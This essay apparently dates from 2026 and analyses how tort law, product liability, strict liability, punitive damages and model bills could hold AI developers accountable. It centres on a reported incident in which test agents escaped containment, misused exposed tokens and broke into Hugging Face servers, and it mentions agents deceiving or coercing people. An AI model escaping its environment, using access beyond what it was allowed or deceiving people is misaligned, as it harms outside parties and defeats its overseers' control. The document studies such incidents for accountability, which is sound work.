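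*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that investigators need time to verify evidence, authority to examine the company's decisions, and access that continues when their conclusions are unwelcome. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader asked for access like the NTSB's and for legislation to compel it after sufficiently severe incidents.

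These criticisms are fair, though OpenAI gave outsiders access within ten days of learning what had happened, when no law required it to, and gave them more data when they asked. But the outsiders had no right to the access or the data. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence, but they can also take the company to court, which gives its lawyers good reason to release as little as possible. None of the investigators was like the NTSB, which has the power to obtain evidence but not to punish.

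### What a root-cause investigation would need

In late July, METR published its own proposal for investigating serious incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. METR's survey of internal models at four companies, published in May, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

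Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training. If a round of training had rewarded similar behaviour, for example, they would ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove the tendency or only block the route the agents had used.

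| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
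| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without some of the data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

Running the main model again would be the most informative and the riskiest of these steps. OpenAI had a good safety reason to lock it away, but an investigator who can't repeat the behaviour has to infer its cause from records. A law could require the developer to keep an encrypted copy of the model and let investigators run it on isolated computers under agreed precautions. It could also require developers to preserve logs from the first serious alert, which would have covered the messages erased on 6 July.

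METR's list is mostly about the models. To answer the Princeton report's questions about managers' decisions, investigators would also need staff notes and approval records, and the freedom to question the people involved. The NTSB routinely examines such decisions, including those about maintenance and training.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with a narrower one that gives the public the basic facts. Similarly, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days and addresses the cause later.

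## Negligence and product liability

The outsiders who studied the July break-in could examine how the agents had behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which would be the main question in a negligence suit.

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a builder leaves a hole in the pavement uncovered overnight and a pedestrian falls in and breaks a leg. The builder owed passers-by a duty of care and breached it by leaving the hole open. The breach caused the fall, because a cover would have prevented it, and a broken leg is damage that the law compensates. The pedestrian must show that each of the four elements is more likely true than not, and gets nothing if any one fails.

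### How much care is enough

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Nobody was aboard, and a bargeman on duty might have saved it. The judge, Learned Hand, compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). On his test, an owner who omits the precaution is negligent if:

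*B < P × L*

Few precautions remove a danger completely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer is about to test a model that has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a $20 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. That $30 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer owes it to the people at risk. Spending another $20 million to cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1% would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, so the developer could leave out that extra safeguard without being negligent, even if the loss then happened.

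The answer depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the first safeguard cut the chance of disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points, the developer would not have to adopt it, and expert witnesses for the two sides could easily disagree by more than that. Juries don't usually do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The Hand test is still a good guide to what the lawyers will argue about, which is whether the company passed up a cheap way to prevent a serious harm.

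A developer may argue that its competitors took no more care than it did. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but the two tugs pulling these barges had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied them at the time. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and courts decide what care requires.

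*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts still treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that does less than its rivals is therefore at greater legal risk than one that does the same. But industry custom should count for little where a handful of companies all gain from moving quickly. Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule, since courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, who would hold AI developers to a similar professional standard, which could make common practice a much better defence.

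### The July break-in as a negligence case

Under settled law, a developer owes a duty of care to people whose bodies or property its work foreseeably endangers, even people it has never dealt with. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought a company could plausibly be liable if its researchers asked a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the test environment and damaged machines around the world. The duty can also include guarding against theft. In a case about the 2001 anthrax letters, Florida's highest court held in 2008 that a laboratory storing anthrax had to take care that nobody stole it and used it to kill. A court could reason the same way about stolen model weights, though none seems to have done so yet.

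Whether OpenAI breached its duty is an open question. A plaintiff would point to specific precautions it failed to take, such as stopping the test on 27 June or monitoring it properly. If a week's pause would have cost $1 million and an intrusion would have caused $20 million of damage, OpenAI should have paused as long as doing so would have cut the chance of an intrusion by more than 5 percentage points. Because staff had seen agents moving through the research network, a jury could well believe that a pause would have cut the chance by that much.

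The plaintiff would also have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on an outside company. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier incident that is relevant here. On 26 May, agents in a different research project found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed on the internet, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a web proxy there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before that attack. A plaintiff would want to know when staff learned of the earlier incident, because courts judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, at the time.

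OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A jury isn't supposed to use hindsight, so this admits less than it seems to. California's rules of evidence also stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A plaintiff therefore couldn't use OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts to prove that it was careless not to have one in June.

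OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the intrusion, but to prove causation the plaintiff must show that it would not have happened without the careless part of OpenAI's conduct. This is hard to show for some of OpenAI's decisions. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, closed the hole they knew about and restarted, the agents might have escaped anyway. Something similar happened in July, when staff closed one hole on 5 July and agents found another on 8 July. The lack of monitoring is easier to connect to the harm, because OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

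The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many claims against developers, since nobody can trace how one more round of testing would have changed such an opaque system. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help a plaintiff in the July case, although other courts may be stricter. A jury could also put some of the blame on Hugging Face for the flaws in its servers and reduce its compensation accordingly.

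Damage is the hardest element. *The five-day gap*, by Cameron, recounts that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. This cost money, but nobody was hurt. American courts are generally reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks but recovered nothing, because the propeller belonged to someone else. The rule prevents one accident from producing an almost unlimited number of claims. If the attack had taken Hugging Face offline, the rule would probably have barred claims by the millions of developers who use the site.

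Hugging Face itself has a better argument, because the agents interfered with its own servers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court ruled that a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff were not a trespass on the company's computers, because they neither damaged the machines nor stopped them working properly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering someone's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner must spend a lot of money understanding and defending against the threat. He concludes that existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) offers the owner no remedy.

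The July break-in was more serious than this because the agents took full control of at least one server. A court might accept that as property damage and award the cost of rebuilding. It is much less clear that Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigation or any lost business.

### The lawsuit over the break-in

Hugging Face has not tested these questions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and contribute $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

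A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. It sued under California's computer-crime law, not for negligence. That law forbids knowingly entering someone's computer system, or causing someone else to enter it, without permission (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST is asking the court to prevent a repeat (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

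The computer-crime law avoids the difficulty about economic loss because unauthorised access is itself the wrong. But the law requires acting "knowingly", and nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion while it was happening. One of the agents wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but it isn't obvious that an agent's reasoning counts as the company's knowledge. According to a commentary on Mondaq, there is a similar obstacle under the federal hacking statute, which requires intent.

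LASST's first answer is a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law leaves open whose knowledge counts. LASST's second answer is its allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. Proving that would make the case much stronger, but LASST will probably need OpenAI's internal records.

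### Product liability and its three kinds of defect

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that defective products cause. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What is wrong | Ordinary example | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One item differs from the maker's own design | A bottle with a crack in its neck | A corrupted copy of a model |
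| Design | Every item has the same avoidable danger | A car whose fuel tank bursts in minor collisions | A chatbot whose instructions make it agree with users, even delusional ones |
| Warning | The maker fails to mention a danger | A medicine whose label omits a side effect | A companion app that doesn't warn parents about sexual conversations |

A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. Claims about design and warnings are usually closer to negligence, because courts compare the product's risks with its benefits or with those of a safer alternative. Flaws in a model's behavior normally appear in every copy, so most claims about chatbots concern design or warnings.

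Plaintiffs still have good reasons to prefer product liability. In California, once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the harm, the maker can be liable unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the maker was careless. Product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers.

Product liability covers only products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed, so it is poorly suited to internal testing. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the July attack. It sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies that took part were its own, and it ran them without the safeguards that customers get. A court would have to interpret distribution very broadly to cover those copies.

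Ramakrishnan also sees a problem with applying product liability to released models. It directs a jury's attention to the finished product, while a developer's mistake may lie in how it tested or supervised the model. Suppose a developer employs people to review suspicious conversations, and they overlook a user who is planning a cyberattack. The model's design may be sound, but the company was still careless, and a jury that has to think about alternative designs could miss that carelessness.

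The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group offers to state legislatures, would settle whether AI is a product by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. In deciding whether a model is defective, courts would have to consider how the developer tested it, how well the developer protected the weights, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. This would address much of Ramakrishnan's concern about procedure. The bill also defines a deployer to include someone who uses a model only for their own purposes, so it might reach internal use. However, it doesn't clearly cover a model the developer never releases, and a sponsor who wanted to cover a case like July's should add that.

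### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia brought the first major case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

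In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. No jury had decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. The ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs, but it came from one trial judge at an early stage, and other courts don't have to follow it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a rival Google product. In its reply, OpenAI said Raine already had a mental illness. The claim about rushed testing concerns breach and the claim about earlier illness concerns causation, both familiar elements of negligence.

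Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, several of them over suicides. In December, the bank handling a murdered woman's estate also sued, alleging that before her son killed her, ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. That case will test what OpenAI owes to someone who was not its user. When Ramakrishnan's article appeared in the summer of 2026, courts had only started to deal with these first cases.

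Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue. That same year, a federal judge in California treated some of the platforms' features as products. OpenAI could therefore face different rules in different states for the same chatbot.

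### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace one from 1985, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

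The directive makes this easier. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

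These rules would help a family like the Raines much more than a company like Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data they don't use for work. A maker can avoid liability by proving that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, which would protect most internal testing.

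The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of the remaining cases. It applied to fault-based claims, including those by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent breaks into a European business's servers, the business therefore still depends on its country's law of negligence, or the local equivalent.

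### Ramakrishnan's case for a wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly for its breadth. The same model can be used as a tutor, a sales agent or a hacking tool, and it can cause harm when it is tested, stolen, released for free download or sold. A duty to take reasonable care covers all of these cases, while product liability covers only some. He also prefers negligence to strict liability because it lets courts consider the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. But he thinks judges should change negligence law in two ways, one of them to do with the kinds of harm it covers.

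If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer usually has no negligence claim against the developer under the ordinary rule on economic loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and talks about share prices. The trader owes nothing to someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money. Existing doctrine doesn't distinguish the two cases, though most people would see a great difference between them.

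He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a human did them. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm would go too far. For example, it might make OpenAI liable to people who grieved when it withdrew GPT-4o, a model some of them had become deeply attached to.

New York's highest court took a similar step in 2023, when it let a charity sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded the charity. The loss was purely financial, but the court allowed the claim because the bank allegedly had reason to know that the employee was a risk. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to its agent than an employer is to an employee, because it made the agent, not just hired it. Many developers have also promised governments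 that they will guard against this kind of behaviour.

For the database example, he suggests that courts borrow from the federal hacking statute. A company in Hugging Face's position could then recover its investigation costs from a careless developer without showing damage to its property. His proposal mostly concerns agents that a developer releases, so a court would need to extend it to agents that escape from a test. That extension seems small, because the victim suffers the same loss either way. Persuading judges to relax the economic-loss rule at all would be harder, since they have defended it for about a century.

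### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's other reform concerns proof. In the 1863 English case *Byrne v. Boadle*, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what the workers had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

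Ramakrishnan would apply it to AI. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the judge would let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still show how carefully it had tested the model, and the jury could decide in its favor. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff would have to prove causation and damage under either version.

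The malfunction rule would matter most for smaller claims. Suppose a family has a 70% chance of winning $600,000, so its claim is worth $420,000 on average. If the family needs $500,000 of expert work to prove what the developer did wrong, it won't sue. If the rule reduced that cost to $100,000, the claim would be worth bringing, and the developer would have a reason to offer a settlement.

Judges would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests counting behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. The July attack seems to meet both tests. A human who broke into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a crime, and other companies don't expect to be attacked during a developer's test.

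One drawback is that plaintiffs might investigate less if they don't have to prove carelessness. A family that must prove it has a reason to look for internal emails, which can also inform regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it would be unfair to make injured people bear the burden of informing the public. He also expects them to keep looking for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can lead to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

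### What victims cannot see

In a negligence case the victim has to prove what the developer did wrong, and the developer usually holds the evidence. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. Outsiders learned about the decision not to stop the test on 27 June mainly because OpenAI chose to publish it. A plaintiff can demand internal documents after a judge allows a suit to proceed, but first needs to know enough to make a believable accusation. Experts who could interpret the documents are also scarce, and Ramakrishnan notes that many of them used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

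His malfunction rule works well when a victim knows that a model caused the harm and the model obviously malfunctioned. It is less useful if thieves steal a model and use it to attack a hospital. The model would be doing what the thieves asked, and the developer's mistake would be in its own security, which the hospital can't see. The rule doesn't help at all if the victim never finds out that AI was involved, as in van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login.

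Better records would help with the cases in between. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after they deploy or release a model. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. For internal testing, the duty to keep records would need to begin with the first test, since the developer may never release the model.

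## Strict liability for dangerous activities

A victim who can't see how a developer made its decisions would have an easier case under strict liability, because the developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. Courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should also apply it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

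### From a flooded mine to the modern test

In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired engineers to build a reservoir. They came across old mine shafts and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands knew nothing about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Judge Colin Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868 but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Modern English courts have confined the rule to exceptional dangers and to damage to land, so it would be little help to a company attacked over the internet.

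American courts took the idea further and apply it to what they call abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of judge-made law are influential, listed six factors for identifying them in 1977:

| Factor | Training and testing frontier models |
|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm | Models have escaped tests at several companies, mostly with little damage |
| Harm likely to be great if it happens | Possibly enormous, though no catastrophe has happened yet |
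| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Disputed |
| The activity is uncommon | Only a few companies do it |
| The place is unsuitable | Of little use, since an agent online can reach almost anywhere |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed, and the value may be very large |

Under the Institute's simpler 2010 version, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

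Courts have decided many cases by asking whether reasonable care could make the activity safe. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, at a yard near Chicago. The railway company sued the chemical's manufacturer for the cost of the clean-up, but in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that tank cars don't usually leak if people maintain and inspect them properly, so negligence law could deal with the danger.

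OpenAI could make the same argument about the July break-in. If the agents escaped only because the test environment had a connection that OpenAI could have removed, then care would have prevented the escape. That argument would help OpenAI against a strict liability claim but hurt it against a negligence claim, and a plaintiff can bring both at once. To win on strict liability, the plaintiff would emphasise that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Henson argues more broadly in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that AI fits the doctrine because its creators admit they don't know what it can do.

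It is also unclear how long frontier development will remain uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects more companies to build models with dangerous abilities, which would make the doctrine harder to apply. An activity can be common even when only one company does it. The 2010 version gives the example of an electricity company whose wires reach most of the buildings in a town. A chatbot that much of the population uses seems similar to this example, but a hacking test on an unreleased model does not.

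Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. A shop that sells a gun is not strictly liable for a shooting. Ramakrishnan raises this as an obstacle for claims about released models, but a developer testing its own model is the user. The doctrine therefore seems to fit internal testing better than release, which is the reverse of product liability. Hugging Face would still have to show physical harm, so it would face the same argument as in a negligence case about whether the agents had damaged its property.

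### The harm that careful companies can ignore

Economists prefer strict liability for a different reason. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when it decides how much of the activity to do.

Shavell put this into algebra too. Let *z* be the number of times a company does something and *b(z)* the total benefit, with *x* again the cost of care and *p(x)h* the expected harm, this time on each occasion. Society does best when the company maximises:

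*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*

Under negligence, a company that spends the required amount on care does not have to pay for the harm it causes, so it maximises *b(z) − zx*, which omits that harm. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, so the choice that is best for the company is also best for society.

Suppose a developer could do four runs of a hacking test, worth $10 million, $6 million, $3 million and $1 million to it respectively. Each run costs $500,000, including every reasonable precaution, and still leaves $2 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable precautions doesn't pay for that harm, so it does all four runs because each is worth more than $500,000. Under strict liability it does pay for the harm, which raises the expected cost of each run to $2.5 million, so it stops after three. The fourth run would have earned the developer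 $500,000 while causing $2 million of expected harm to outsiders.

Weil thinks courts applying negligence would miss this kind of excess. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have built the model at all. In a manuscript from July 2026 that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, in which case a plaintiff could not point to a precaution the developer failed to take.

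Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead with something too dangerous can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

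He is probably right that a jury could condemn the release of a model that nobody could make safe. But his examples concern whether to do something at all, while Shavell's argument is about how often to do it. It is much harder to imagine a jury finding that three runs of a test were reasonable and the fourth was negligent.

### Weil's punitive damages

Strict liability alone would not make developers account for the worst outcomes, because human extinction would leave no one to sue and a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company before it paid all the damages. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for these risks earlier, when a less serious accident reveals them.

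Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. These patients can sue for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages to their compensation to cover the chance that a system that deceives people could have done something far worse.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident that victims can sue over. For the developer's expected liability to cover both risks, damages for the smaller accident would have to include an extra $10 billion, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million.

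The punitive award would make much more expensive precautions worth buying. A $40 million safeguard that halved both chances would save the developer about $50 million in expected payments. With ordinary compensation alone, it would save only $250,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

Weil divides the punitive damages among plaintiffs with a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

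*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

*S* is one plaintiff's punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $100 million in the example. *C<sub>P</sub>* is that plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay when it made its decision, here 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. If a single plaintiff suffered the whole $50 million loss, *C<sub>P</sub>* would be 100 times *C<sub>T</sub>*, so the punitive award would be 100 times *N*, the same $10 billion.

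The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average across all the injuries people could sue over. If halving the chance of deceiving patients would halve the catastrophic risk, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1. If halving the chance of wrong medical advice would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 0.2. Deceived patients would get five times as much in punitive damages as patients given wrong advice who suffered the same injury.

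The post is less clear about how a court should measure *C<sub>T</sub>*. It defines the term as an expected amount, but also suggests that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. In the example, a court that used the actual $50 million would award only $100 million. Since the accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay just $1 million for a $100 million risk. A legislature that adopted the formula would need to specify whether courts should use expected or actual harm.

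*N* is harder to estimate than anything juries normally have to estimate. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both chances were 1 in 100, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the combined chances for the listed dangers would give a minimum, because testers will not think of everything. The estimate would have to use what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. Lowering one of the two chances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the award from $10 billion to $100 million, so the outcome of the trial would depend heavily on which expert the jury believed.

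The scheme also depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount that anyone could insure. With only 10, they probably wouldn't deter the worst risks. Developers might also concentrate on preventing the warning shots instead of reducing the catastrophic risk. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula should give so much weight to how closely the two risks are related. If a developer made the small accident half as likely without reducing the catastrophic risk, the award would double, so the developer's expected payment would stay the same unless it eliminated the small accidents altogether.

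### Legal limits on punitive awards

Courts couldn't easily adopt this proposal under existing law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages even when a legislature authorizes them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 on a repainted car. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $10 billion award above is 200 times the compensation. If a court were limited to nine times the compensation, it could award only $450 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil's method requires.

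An earlier decision, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil some support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm had it succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. Most of the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on other people. A statute would at least warn developers in advance, one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

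### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a draft that any state legislature could adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to apply the six factors.

The bill covers companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develop or control a frontier model. It also covers a parent company that manages the work from day to day, but not a passive investor. To count as a frontier model, a system must work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the training threshold as a feature of the model, but in the bill it applies to the company. Under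 the bill's wording, a company that had crossed the threshold once would also be liable for its frontier models trained with fewer operations, as some recent ones were.

Four kinds of harm trigger liability:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. So the bill might apply to a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year. California's SB 53 would not treat those deaths as a catastrophe because it counts only harm from single incidents.

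A developer could not defend itself by showing that it took care or followed industry practice, or that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It could still argue that the model didn't cause the harm, that the harm was too small, or that the victim sued too late. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

Under the bill, if one company trains a model and another substantially retrains it, a victim could recover full damages from either, and that company could then seek a share from the other. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. The bill exempts deployers, distributors, cloud companies, ordinary users and universities from strict liability, though victims could still sue them for negligence. A developer could not use contracts to force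 victims into arbitration or to make customers cover its losses. The institute says developers now use such contracts to push liability onto small businesses that can do little to test or fix the model. A state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million for each violation, with no limit if the harm was to critical infrastructure.

The July break-in would not have come close to triggering the bill, and neither would most of the near misses that Weil wants to charge developers for. The two proposals cover mostly different accidents, because the bill applies only to disasters so large that a developer may be unable to pay, while Weil relies on smaller ones in which it can. If a state adopted only the bill, a developer would face strict liability for $1.1 billion in damage but only negligence and product liability for $900 million.

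### The proposals in Congress

By autumn 2026, holding developers liable had support in both parties. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubted existing American law covered agents acting on their own.

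Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on the subject on 30 September. He said that agents are a product, and that if a company recklessly makes one that shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also saw the intent requirement in hacking laws as an obstacle.

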